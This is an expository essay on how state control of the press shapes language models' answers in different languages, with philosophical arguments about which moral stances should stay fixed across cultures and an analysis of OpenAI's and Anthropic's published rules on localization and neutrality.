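If control of the press affects answers about China, it should also affect answers about other countries. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. Vietnamese, Turkish, Polish and Swedish meet this threshold, but Spanish does not. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

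In countries with less press freedom, the local-language answer was more often the one that favored the government. In the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favorable, or the local-language one was more critical.

When the researchers asked about the United States and China in the same languages, the relationship with press freedom mostly disappeared. This suggests that the languages of less free countries don't make models kinder to governments in general, though they did make the models somewhat friendlier to China. The original pattern remained when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the basis for comparison, except for one Claude model when the comparison language was Chinese. This suggests that unusual English answers don't explain the pattern.

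The *Nature* paper was in review for almost a year and a half, and the models it tested were out of date when it appeared, so the researchers reran several of the studies on newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across 38 countries (the original 37 and China), the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Each country's score averages well over a hundred questions, so press freedom predicts a country's average much better than it predicts any one answer.

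Unlike the original, the rerun left out any question that a model refused in either language, according to *Cross-National Audit*, the project's page on the method. GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5 percent of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 percent, so its results cover only the questions it answered in both languages.

Newer and larger models also reproduce more of the state-coordinated phrases from memory, according to *Memorization Evidence*. Part of that increase may come from a difference in the test, because the researchers told only the newer models to continue the text without comment.

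### Which links are causal?

The Llama experiment is causal evidence that training on scripted news changes a model's answers, because the researchers changed the training text and compared the results. The comparisons between Chinese and English prompts are also experiments, and they show that the language of the prompt changes what commercial models answer. The researchers could not directly test whether scripted news causes that difference, because only the companies could remove the news from the training data and retrain the models. The comparison of countries shows a strong correlation (−0.89), but it does not establish causation.

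Waight and colleagues concede that each result on its own could have a more benign explanation than state intervention. Chinese writing with no official involvement may be friendlier to China than English writing is. In countries with a free press, news outlets compete for readers who want bad news, which could make the local text more critical without government involvement. Press freedom also tends to go with wealth and democracy, and the comparison cannot fully separate their effects.

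They argue that state control of the media is the best explanation of all six results together. The argument is persuasive for China, because they found the text in the training data and showed that scripted news has a stronger effect than other news on similar topics. It is weaker for the other countries, where they did not trace the text.

Institutions that don't produce propaganda can also influence models through the same mechanism. In a smaller study of vaccine schedules in more than 59 countries, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies do. A parent who asks about vaccinations in Danish probably wants the Danish schedule, so the influence may be useful here.

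### The case for post-training

Post-training is a rival explanation. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after post-training. They gave the models descriptions of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral. Afterwards, six of the seven had shifted in the direction one would expect from where their developer is based.

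The clearest case was Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Before post-training it showed no clear preference for or against China, and afterwards it favored China at odds of about 18 to one. If Chinese text alone were enough to make a model favor China, the earlier version should have done so too.

The prompt language had a less consistent effect. Five of the seven post-trained models became more favorable to China when prompted in Chinese, but that could easily be chance, and Qwen became less favorable. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) also found only marginal differences between English, Russian, French and Chinese when models compared one country with another.

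These findings don't refute Waight and colleagues, who asked about Chinese leaders and institutions. Scripted text is most common on those subjects, whereas an invented airspace incident has no official script. Bladon and Bent also accept that the models may have had leanings before post-training that a forced choice between two countries didn't reveal.

Pre-training and post-training probably both matter, and they interact. When Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples for Llama into Chinese, the scripted news had a smaller effect. Post-training mostly in English may therefore leave a model's answers in other languages more open to influence from its pre-training data.

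### Whose views does the difference reflect?

Control of the press can cause differences between languages that look like cultural adaptation. Turkmenistan is in the lowest category of the press freedom index. If a model describes the Turkmen government more favorably in Turkmen than in English, it has probably learned from what people there could safely publish. Such text is poor evidence of what Turkmen speakers believe or value, and those who disagree with their government are the least likely to have published anything.

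The influence can also reach people who live under a different government. In the Llama experiment, mainland scripted news most affected answers in traditional Chinese, after simplified Chinese was set aside. People use the traditional script in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Taiwan has its own elected government and a free press. Taiwanese users' circumstances give a model no reason to favor Beijing's account of Chinese politics, but the characters shared by the two scripts push the model toward that account.

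Some differences between languages do match what people think. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate 20 statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Half the statements favored Russia and half favored Ukraine. On a scale from −100 (fully pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (fully pro-Russian), the average was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, including Russian.

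When Chupilkin matched the languages to countries, the scores correlated at 0.57 with the share of people who view Russia favorably, across the 35 countries with survey data. They also correlated with votes at the United Nations and aid to Ukraine. But people form their views of a war partly from the news, so a match with public opinion doesn't rule out the influence of the press. Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training data, but didn't trace any of it there.

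The low score in Sango could also result from the model's poor ability in the language. A model with little ability in a language will answer more or less at random, which would push its score toward zero and make it look relatively pro-Russian. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) lists uneven ability as one possible cause of political differences between languages, along with the phrasing of translations and the cultural assumptions in the training text.

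Censorship could affect moral advice as well as political answers. If a government bans sympathetic writing about homosexuality, the remaining text will express more disapproval than the country's parents feel, and a model trained on it might repeat that disapproval when advising a parent with a gay son. Waight and colleagues did not test this, and Piper found that ChatGPT's advice to such a parent was much the same in six languages. The possibility is still a reason not to treat a harsher answer in some language as the authentic view of its speakers. Surveys can help separate opinion from the effects of censorship, though people in such countries may also be guarded with interviewers.

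Governments have less reason to script answers to other questions, such as whether work should come before spare time, and differences between languages on those questions may well have cultural roots. Researchers have to work out the cause for each question separately.

### Why matching the answers would not remove the influence

A developer could remove the differences by adding a translation step that users don't see. The system would translate a Chinese question into English, answer it in English and translate the answer back. Chinese and English speakers would then get the same answer, and the model would score high on a test of cross-lingual consistency.

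Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove only "a visible symptom". The scripted news would still be in the training data, and in the Llama experiment it made the English answers more favorable too, though by less than the Chinese ones. Chinese speakers would also get whatever slant the English text has, since powerful institutions write in English as well. Outside researchers would lose their main way of detecting the influence, comparing a model's answers in two languages.

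Similar answers in two languages do not prove that a model is free of state influence. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, DeepSeek's answer was more favorable to China for 99 percent of the questions, in both English and Chinese. Comparing only DeepSeek's English and Chinese answers with each other could miss most of this difference.

If governments start to target training data on purpose, hiding the symptom will make them harder to catch. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article for the political science site Good Authority, says the researchers have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models. But Hendrix (2026), in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda*, quotes an editor at NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, who says that state-backed outlets often publish false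 claims mainly to get them into AI models.

Cleaning up the training data would address the cause more directly, but chatbots also search the web while they answer. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, points out in *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026) that many prominent Western news outlets charge readers and block AI companies' crawlers, while state media are free to read. Chatbots therefore often send users to state media. A system that searched in English and translated the result would give everyone the same answer, but that answer could still be based on a government's own account of events.

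## What should stay the same across cultures, and what may differ?

Knowing why a model's answers differ between languages doesn't settle whether they should. People who want models to adapt often argue that moral advice should vary because moral views vary around the world. This argument conflates three claims, and cultural adaptation requires only the weakest.

### Three claims about moral difference

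Descriptive relativism is a strong form of the claim that cultures disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) defines it as the view that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and much more significant than the agreements. Standard examples are disagreements over polygamy, arranged marriage and severe punishments for blasphemy. Researchers can test this view because it is about what people believe. Critics also have evidence, since versions of the Golden Rule appear in Confucian and Buddhist texts, and many otherwise different societies forbid lying, stealing and killing. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviews social science in which cultures generally share the same values but differ in how much weight they give each one.

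Metaethical relativism is the bolder claim that moral truth itself depends on the culture. On this view, "polygamy is wrong" can be true in one society and false in another, and neither society has made a mistake. Disagreement between cultures doesn't prove this, because people can disagree about a question that has one right answer. Relativists therefore add the premise that many moral disagreements come from frameworks with too little in common for reason to settle them.

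The most modest claim is that the same principle can require different actions in different places. For example, a parent in Amsterdam who wants to keep a gay son safe can let him tell whomever he likes that he is gay. In Uganda, where gay sex can lead to life imprisonment, the same concern means keeping the news within a small circle.

In the earlier notation, a single rule $g(q, c)$ can take account of every user's situation. A relativist would write $g_c(q, c)$ instead, because in their view the principles behind the rule change with the culture. Either rule can give different answers in different countries, so a model can adapt to people's circumstances without anyone having to accept relativism. Adaptation doesn't require deep disagreement between cultures either, although what people believe is often one of the circumstances. For example, a woman who refuses a marriage loses more if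 her relatives will stop speaking to her, and good advice takes that into account whether or not the relatives are right.

Different circumstances don't explain every moral disagreement, however. David Wong's *Moral relativism* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998) lists as exceptions whether it is right to eat animals, the moral status of the fetus, and whether to sacrifice one innocent person for the sake of a hundred. If a model's position on abortion changes with the user's country, someone has to defend the change on grounds other than different circumstances.

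Relativism is less help than it might seem in deciding what may differ across cultures. In its more common form, people judge by the standards of their own group, so a Californian company could apply Californian standards to everybody. In another form, the standards that count are those of the person being judged, but it's unclear which standards apply when that person belongs to several groups, as a British woman with Pakistani parents does. Relativism also doesn't clearly imply tolerance, because if moral duties hold only relative to a culture, so does the duty to be tolerant.

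### A marriage question from two countries

Suppose two 24-year-old women, one in Leeds and one in Jaipur, send a chatbot the same message in English. Each says her parents have found her a husband and she has met him twice, and asks whether to say yes.

The British government's guidance *What is forced marriage* distinguishes arranged from forced marriage. In an arranged marriage, the families take the lead in choosing, but both people are free to refuse. Forcing someone to marry can bring up to seven years in prison, according to the government's page *Forced marriage*, and a person at risk can ask a family court for a Forced Marriage Protection Order. India, where parents arrange most marriages, has no order of that name, and a woman under pressure there would have to rely on other laws and local organizations.

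So the model should give the two women different information about where to get help. It is harder to decide how much a parent's judgment should count, and what to say when a woman says "yes" mainly to spare her family disgrace.

### Thin and thick morality

In *Thick and Thin*, the political philosopher Michael Walzer (1994) holds that every society has a "thick" morality, bound up with its own history and culture, and that the features these moralities share make up a "thin" one. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* lists objections to tyranny, brutality and oppression of the poor among the shared features. Walzer thinks thin morality allows outsiders to recognize an injustice and side with its victims, but is too limited to settle how a society should distribute its goods. He concludes that people should use thick arguments among fellow citizens and thin ones when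 they talk to, or about, people abroad.

An AI company is a foreigner in almost every country where people use its chatbot. Walzer's view, applied to chatbots, suggests that a model should oppose coercion in both Leeds and Jaipur, but leave the proper role of parents to local argument. Local approval would not excuse a marriage made under threat. In a 2018 preface, Walzer says that extreme religious views are open to thin criticism on behalf of their victims, including heretics and apostates.

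The difficulty is deciding where coercion begins. Walzer has argued elsewhere that norms common to all societies have to be extremely general, since societies differ over matters such as who counts as "innocent". The same is true of consent. Nearly everyone opposes forcing a woman to marry, but some people count only threats and violence as force, while others also count a mother's weeks of tears. Even culturally close countries disagree. The British guidance makes no distinction between arranged and forced marriage for anyone under 18, whereas many American states still let 17-year-olds marry with a parent's or judge's approval. Thin morality is enough for a model to judge the confiscation of a passport, but not a case where a daughter agrees to marry out of shame.

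### Overlapping consensus

Common ground between moralities also matters to John Rawls, and Kelly (2018), in *Justice and Communitarian Identity Politics*, uses Rawls's term for it, "overlapping consensus", to explain Walzer's minimum. But Rawls was addressing a different problem, how a democracy can stay united when its citizens disagree about the purpose of life. The argument in Rawls (1987), *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, runs roughly as follows:

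1. In a free society, people will always hold conflicting religious, philosophical and moral doctrines.
2. Only oppressive use of state power could keep everyone agreed on one of those doctrines.
3. People can reach the same political principles from different starting points.
4. Therefore a democracy should base its main institutions on principles that the opposing doctrines can each endorse for their own moral reasons.

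For example, a believer whose faith teaches toleration, a follower of Kant or Mill, and someone who simply finds the political principles convincing can all support the same basic liberties. Rawls distinguishes this overlapping consensus from a truce. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that rulers should suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, each group would keep supporting the principles even if it came to dominate.

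Rawls's principles are for the basic institutions of constitutional democracies, and extending them to a chatbot's advice is a stretch. An overlapping consensus could support a law that requires consent to marriage, but not Kant's ideal of autonomy or Mill's ideal of individuality, because Rawls thinks many citizens of democracies don't share those ideals. If his principles do extend to chatbots, one that tells both women their lives will only be their own if they find a husband themselves is promoting one doctrine among many, even in Leeds. Without relying on Mill, it can still tell them that they are free to refuse.

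Rawls concedes that an overlapping consensus is often impossible until people's beliefs change. *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political* goes further, arguing that reasonable people also disagree about most of politics, so the consensus covers only a few highly abstract matters. A model that could draw only on those matters could say little about most of the questions people ask it.

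### The same norm for different reasons

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor extends Rawls's idea from the citizens of one democracy to whole civilizations. He separates norms of conduct from the reasons people give for them, and argues that people can agree on the norms even when their reasons are incompatible. The language of human rights mixes the two by combining legal protections with a Western philosophy that puts the individual first. Taylor concludes that a world consensus should be about norms, with each tradition supplying its own justification, and that it may not take the form of rights.

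Saying "I have a right to life" instead of "it is wrong to kill me" shows what is particular about rights: it makes the protection something like my property, which I can help to enforce and in principle give up. Even supposedly neutral substitutes for rights carry some history. Taylor reports that one scholar proposed "human dignity" as the universal value, and another objected that dignity is a favorite term of the same Western philosophy.

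This suggests that a model could vary its reasons while keeping its stance. It could tell the woman in Leeds that she has a legal right to refuse. If a Muslim woman asked about her faith's position, it could tell her that many Muslim scholars consider a marriage invalid without the bride's consent. To stay honest, the model should attribute this view to those scholars and not pretend to share the faith.

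But people who accept a norm for different reasons may disagree about unusual cases. Suppose a woman doesn't want the marriage but goes along with it. If the norm protects her right to refuse, she can waive that right, and there may be no further objection. If the norm is instead a duty of parents not to press a reluctant daughter, her parents still do wrong by pressing her. Taylor is optimistic that an unforced consensus is possible but admits that it isn't clear exactly what people would agree on.

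### Fair principles for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies these ideas to AI. He doubts that any existing moral theory contains the whole truth, and adds that even a true theory wouldn't persuade everyone. Building AI on one doctrine would therefore impose it on people who reasonably reject it. But people who disagree about morality may still accept principles for a limited subject if they are chosen through a fair process. Gabriel concludes that the task is to find fair principles for AI rather than to find the true morality and program it in.

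Gabriel considers letting each society govern AI by its own principles of justice, but sees three limits. Some practices are oppressive even though most people in a society support them. Societies with decent but different principles can still come into conflict. And AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide by country.

Gabriel therefore looks for agreement at the global level. Human rights are the obvious candidate because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all defended them, often for different reasons. Rights against violence and interference have wide support but give little guidance on other matters. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. A separate review of 84 AI ethics documents found that they were converging on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but interpreted them differently. It also found that Africa,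 Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in writing the documents. Gabriel judged that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature".

Another of Gabriel's proposals uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. If you chose a chatbot's rules this way, you would not know whether you would be the daughter or one of her parents, or which country you would live in. You would probably want the daughter to be able to refuse and to find help. But you might also be a daughter who trusts her parents' choice, so you would not want the chatbot to treat every arranged marriage as abuse. This method gives more definite guidance than searching for existing agreement. However, someone who believes that God gave parents authority over marriage may refuse to set that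 belief aside, even for a thought experiment.

Nobody has yet carried out a process that meets Gabriel's standard. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (Schuster and Kilov, 2025) argues that neither crowdsourcing, training on human preferences, nor giving a model a written constitution makes the model's answers legitimate where people reasonably disagree. In a later talk, *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) still defended fair processes, and added that the resulting principles should be sensitive to context and that developers owe a justification to everyone AI affects.

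All four philosophers' ideas would allow a model to uphold the freedom to refuse a match in every culture while varying the practical information it gives. None of their ideas justifies more enthusiasm about this match because the message came from Jaipur. The model's answer should depend on whether this woman wants the marriage and how far she trusts her parents, and the model could ask her about both.

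### For and against a fixed stance

A model with a fixed stance takes the same position on a contested question whatever the user's language or country, but its practical advice can still vary with local facts.

The case for consistency across languages is hardest to rebut for bilingual users, since someone who switches languages still has the same decision to make. Supporters of cultural adaptation have no reason to disagree, but this argument doesn't show that people in different countries should get the same answer.

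Honesty may be a reason to extend the argument to different countries. If a chatbot tells one parent that being gay is fine and another that it is a problem to correct, it seems to be telling each of them what they want to hear. People who ask for advice take the answer as a considered judgment, and would feel deceived to learn that a neighbor had received the opposite one. They would feel this even if the model had no settled opinion, which is possible given that Labat and colleagues found that most models changed their answers when only the format of the question changed. The model could avoid deceiving anyone by saying openly which views are common where the user lives, so honesty rules out hidden variation more clearly than it rules out all variation.

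A fixed stance is predictable, since a regulator or a school can test a model in one language and know roughly what it will say in others. A model that varied its stance by published rules would be predictable too, though checking it would take much more work. Predictability suffers mainly when a model varies its stance based on guesses about culture that nobody wrote down.

People harmed by local norms, such as a gay teenager in a hostile town or a woman whose relatives are threatening her, have the most to lose from a model that follows majority opinion. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that alignment needs some way to tell legitimate pluralism from preventable harm. Critics can reply that outsiders often misjudge which customs do harm, and that advice to defy a custom can hurt the person who takes it. A woman in Jaipur who leaves home to escape threats because a chatbot suggested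 it may have nowhere to go. That is a good reason for the model to ask about her circumstances before suggesting anything, but it doesn't justify telling her that the threats are acceptable.

#### One company's morality

The main objection to a fixed stance is that it lets one group impose its values on others. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) warns that a model deployed in a hundred countries carries one population's moral defaults into all of them. *Scopes of Alignment* (2025) criticizes developers for applying a single set of values to every context and for all time. Gardels, in *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, argues that ideas of the good life are too diverse for one model, and quotes Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, who has a commercial interest in the argument, on the differences between French and American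 values.

Adapting a model to each country still imposes values on people, because someone has to decide what the local values are, and often that is a government. Gardels notes that China's internet regulator required AI-generated content to "embody core socialist values". The paper that warns about a hundred countries also acknowledges that values within one country vary with age and social position. If a company adapted its model to the national average, it would impose the majority's morality on dissenters instead of its own.

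Adaptation has the same problem, but that doesn't give the company the right to choose for everyone. The objection is most serious when a company keeps many positions the same across cultures. A company that fixes only a few, such as opposition to violence and coercion, imposes much less than one with a worldwide position on how often adults should visit their parents.

#### False universality

A fixed stance can also present the opinions of one time and place as permanent truths. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that any fixed choice "freezes a contingent moral snapshot as if it were universal". Its main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments confined whole populations and many people came to see as a duty what they would earlier have condemned.

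The lockdown example doesn't prove much, because a constant concern for life and liberty can explain lockdowns in new and dangerous circumstances. Attitudes to homosexuality are a better example. They changed within a few decades in many of the countries that produce most English training text, and a model built in 1960 on the respectable opinion of the time would have given parents terrible advice. This supports letting a stance change over time as people find better reasons, but it doesn't show that the stance should differ between two countries at the same time.

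#### Bad advice

A model that applies general principles without regard to a person's relationships can give bad advice. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared models' decisions in moral dilemmas with their predictions of what people would do. The predictions seemed to account for people's loyalty to those close to them, but the models gave that loyalty less weight in their own decisions. The paper connects this with *viśeṣa-dharma*, an Indian idea of duties that belong to a particular person in a particular situation.

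People don't always do what they should, so a model isn't necessarily wrong when its advice differs from common behavior. Many people, for example, would lie to protect a guilty brother. A universal principle can also include special duties, such as looking after one's dependents. It is harder to say how much these duties should weigh against a person's own plans, and supporters of a fixed stance have less to offer on that question. Cultures that share the same values but rank them differently will disagree about whether a son should turn down a job abroad to care for his mother, and neither ranking is plainly a mistake. A model has better grounds for helping him work out what he owes her by his own standards than for applying one ranking worldwide.

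### Describing the views and taking no side

A model could describe the range of views instead of choosing a stance. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that this can only approximate neutrality, because the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, doing nothing favors whichever side is stronger, and even the ideal of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance. But they think neutrality is still worth pursuing because it is a matter of degree.

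Refusing to answer avoids bias in the reply, but it frustrates users and could leave minorities unaware of their rights. Presenting all reasonable views is more useful, but someone has to decide which views are reasonable, long answers tire readers, and equal space can make a weak view look as credible as a strong one.

Readers seem to like balanced answers. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate AI responses on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. They scored approval from 0 to 1 and called a response neutral if it came as close as possible to equal approval from both sides without wasting any approval. In symbols, the neutral response to a prompt $x$ is

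$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}(x)} |s_1(x,y) - s_2(x,y)|,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two sides' approval scores. The set $\mathcal{P}(x)$ contains the responses that no other response beats, meaning that one side's approval can't rise unless the other's falls.

Some responses gave each side's case in a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. On average, the two sides' approval of these responses differed by less than 5 percent, and people's approval of them was less than 10 percent below their approval of responses that took their own side. The models' default responses were less even. Those from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama won more approval from liberals on average, while Grok's did not.

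The result is encouraging for policy debates in one country, but equal approval from two groups doesn't make an answer true, or fair to people outside them. Approval also depends on whom the researchers ask. The invented scores below show how two answers to the same question might score in two countries.

| | Country A, side 1 | Country A, side 2 | Country B, side 1 | Country B, side 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
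| Answer X | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Answer Y | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the only two answers available are X, which is neutral in country A, and Y, which is neutral in country B, a model that gives everyone the same answer won't be neutral in one of the countries. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar choice between "uniform" neutrality, which treats all users alike, and "reflective" neutrality, which gives each user a system that shares their leanings. They list fairness and safety among the weaknesses of reflective neutrality, and loss of user control as the weakness of uniform neutrality.

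### Who decides what is controversial?

Neutrality depends first on which questions are treated as open. A neutral model should describe several views on abortion but not on whether the Earth is round, but many moral questions are settled in one country and disputed in another. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (Yasseri, Spoerri and colleagues, 2013) compared the articles that editors fought over most in ten language editions and found both shared and local disputes. Researchers who test models also encounter both kinds. Of the 24 issues in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, only four were general. The other 20, such as whether four Arab states were justified in blockading Qatar, concerned particular countries.

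*Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) tries to sort issues by whether people agree on them and whether that agreement is global or regional. Its instructions list basic human rights and children's rights as matters of global consensus, and give local laws and "locally recognized historical conclusions" as examples of regional consensus.

Treating regional consensus as settled is risky. A model that did so would treat condemnation of homosexuality as the agreed position in places where the law punishes it. The locally recognized history may also be the government's own version if the government dictates the news.

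Perfect neutrality between countries is therefore impossible, because calling a question open or closed takes a stance, and companies' written rules differ on which questions are open. A model can still describe the disagreement accurately, and in the same way in every language. For example, it can report that most people in the Netherlands accept homosexuality, that most people in Uganda do not, and that both countries have dissenters.

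It may be enough for a student writing an essay, but when a parent asks what to do about a gay son, a reply that stops there isn't neutral between them, because it leaves the decision to the parent, who has more power than the son and is the only one talking to the chatbot.

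## Where do AI developers draw the line, and do their models keep to it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their models should behave. Both want their models not to share opinions on most contested moral questions. OpenAI has also published rules on localization, which come closest to stating what may change between countries.

### What OpenAI lets a country change

Few countries can build a leading model, and governments have told OpenAI they want more than a translated chatbot. Through its OpenAI for Countries program, the company is exploring versions of its global model adapted to local languages, laws and norms. In Estonia it is piloting a ChatGPT for students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. This is mostly an easy case, because Estonian students need the Estonian syllabus just as callers need the local emergency number, although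 history lessons could raise harder questions.

OpenAI set limits on cultural adaptation in February 2026. Some apply wherever its models run, including in versions built with governments. The models must not enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. Nobody may use them for large-scale exclusion or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. OpenAI also commits to protecting users' privacy. These red lines would bar the models from helping a government identify gay citizens in order to arrest them, but might not bar a government's chatbot from speaking of homosexuality with disapproval.

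OpenAI makes further commitments for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. It says people should have easy access to safety-critical information. Localization may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. If the law forces OpenAI to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the content. It must also point out anything added.

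Suppose a country banned information that presents homosexuality as acceptable, and a parent there asked how to support a gay son. ChatGPT might have to leave out local support groups, but it would also have to tell the parent what kind of information it had omitted and that the law was the reason. The parent would then know to look elsewhere. When a government censors the text that a model learns from, the parent gets no such notice. Disclosure doesn't restore the missing information, though, and if the law covered a crisis line for gay teenagers, complying would conflict with the promise of access to safety-critical information.

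### Which users the promises protect

The localization rules are based on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which ranks instructions by authority. The "root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's other rules come next, followed by instructions from developers who build apps on the model, then instructions from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and the model can set them aside because of hints in the conversation. In consumer products, localization must never override anything ranked above a guideline, except to comply with the law.

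OpenAI encourages outside developers, and the administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to keep the consumer commitments too, but it doesn't require them to.

| Commitment | Consumer ChatGPT | Outside apps and organizations' subscriptions |
|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms such as persecution | Binding | Binding |
| No large-scale exclusion or manipulation | Binding | Binding |
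| Privacy | Binding | Binding |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Binding | Encouraged |
| Same substance and balance of facts everywhere | Binding, except where the law intervenes | Encouraged |
| Disclosure of legally required omissions | Binding | Encouraged |

The Estonian pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, a product for educational institutions, so the promise about facts, read literally, doesn't cover the version that OpenAI is localizing. Nothing suggests that Estonia wants to distort facts, and its students can compare answers with the ordinary ChatGPT. But a government that did want to distort them could ask for the same arrangement, and only the red lines and OpenAI's usage policies would restrict it.

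Apps built by outside developers have even more freedom. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. A user who asks whether it believes in affirmative action gets a plain "No" and may never learn about the instruction. A company could similarly run a family-advice app that answers every question about marriage from one religious viewpoint. OpenAI trusts that developers who impose overly restrictive rules will lose customers in an open market. That assumption is reasonable for shopping assistants, but weaker when a ministry of education chooses the chatbot for every school.

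### The gap between facts and stance

Two replies to the parent could contain the same facts, yet one could urge the parent to support the son and the other to change him. A rule about the substance and balance of facts doesn't determine which to give, so the stance depends on other parts of the Spec.

OpenAI wants its models to describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives on moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a side. The exception is fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery, which the models should plainly call wrong. OpenAI illustrates the respect it expects for other cultures with a question about jirgas, councils of elders that settle disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. It approves of a reply that explains why many communities trust the councils and mentions that some of their rulings conflict with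 human rights standards. It rejects a reply suggesting that modern courts should probably replace the councils.

This default leaves some room for the stance to vary. OpenAI asks the model to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it, but doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. A model that measured acceptance country by country could give the case against homosexuality most of the space in Uganda and very little in the Netherlands, and still follow the instruction in both. The exception for human rights doesn't settle the matter either. Nearly everyone condemns genocide and slavery, but governments that punish gay sex deny that they are violating anyone's rights.

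A root-level section on fairness comes closer to requiring a consistent stance. OpenAI tells the model to apply the same reasoning and standards in similar situations and to ignore irrelevant details about people. A proof of the Pythagorean theorem, for example, should get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. By the same logic, two parents whose sons face the same risks should get the same advice whatever their nationality. But it is hard to decide which details are irrelevant, because people disagree about whether a parent's country matters beyond the legal danger.

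OpenAI is clearer about what the model may infer. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can change, because such defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". Writing in Hindi or mentioning that one lives in Cairo is not an instruction, but a user who wants advice from a conservative Muslim standpoint can get it by asking. OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own hidden instructions in products like ChatGPT.

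#### The October 2026 version

OpenAI's newest Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, so the new version groups its guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. Objectivity remains a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed guidance on style, so style, including tone, now largely follows users' preferences.

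The new Spec also adds a default of following relevant social norms, which could have the opposite effect, since letting parents choose a spouse is a norm in many families. The model can treat that norm as a fact about the woman's situation and help her think through the consequences of refusing. But if it treats the norm as a standard for its own advice, it has adopted a stance without anyone asking it to.

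In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged and the overall approach similar. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for cultural questions, where the problems arise in the difficult cases.

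#### When tone carries a stance

OpenAI's examples show how hard it is to separate tone from substance. If a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the model should not reply with a list of ethical reasons for adoption. Each reason might be defensible, but OpenAI objects to the moralistic tone, which could alienate people with good reasons to choose a breeder. Elsewhere, the Model Spec counts selective emphasis as a way of steering users.

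A localized chatbot could do the same on a more serious subject. It might describe a daughter's obedience warmly and mention her right to refuse a marriage in one dry sentence at the end. The reply would include all the facts, but by OpenAI's standards it would still be steering her. An auditor who compared only the facts in two countries' versions would miss this.

#### Who agreed to these rules?

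For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about the rules in its Model Spec. It found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and it made changes in response to some of the disagreements. This is a good start, but 1,000 people spread evenly over the world's countries would be about five per country. A survey of that size can find rules that many people dislike, but it can't establish that Nigerians or Estonians accept them.

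### Claude's constitution and other developers

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies less on ranked rules than OpenAI's Spec does and more on character and judgment. Anthropic wants people of many traditions, religions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude. It also wants Claude to help people on their own terms and be wary of reducing the world's diversity. Anthropic adds that this pluralism doesn't require Claude to be bland or to avoid every stance.

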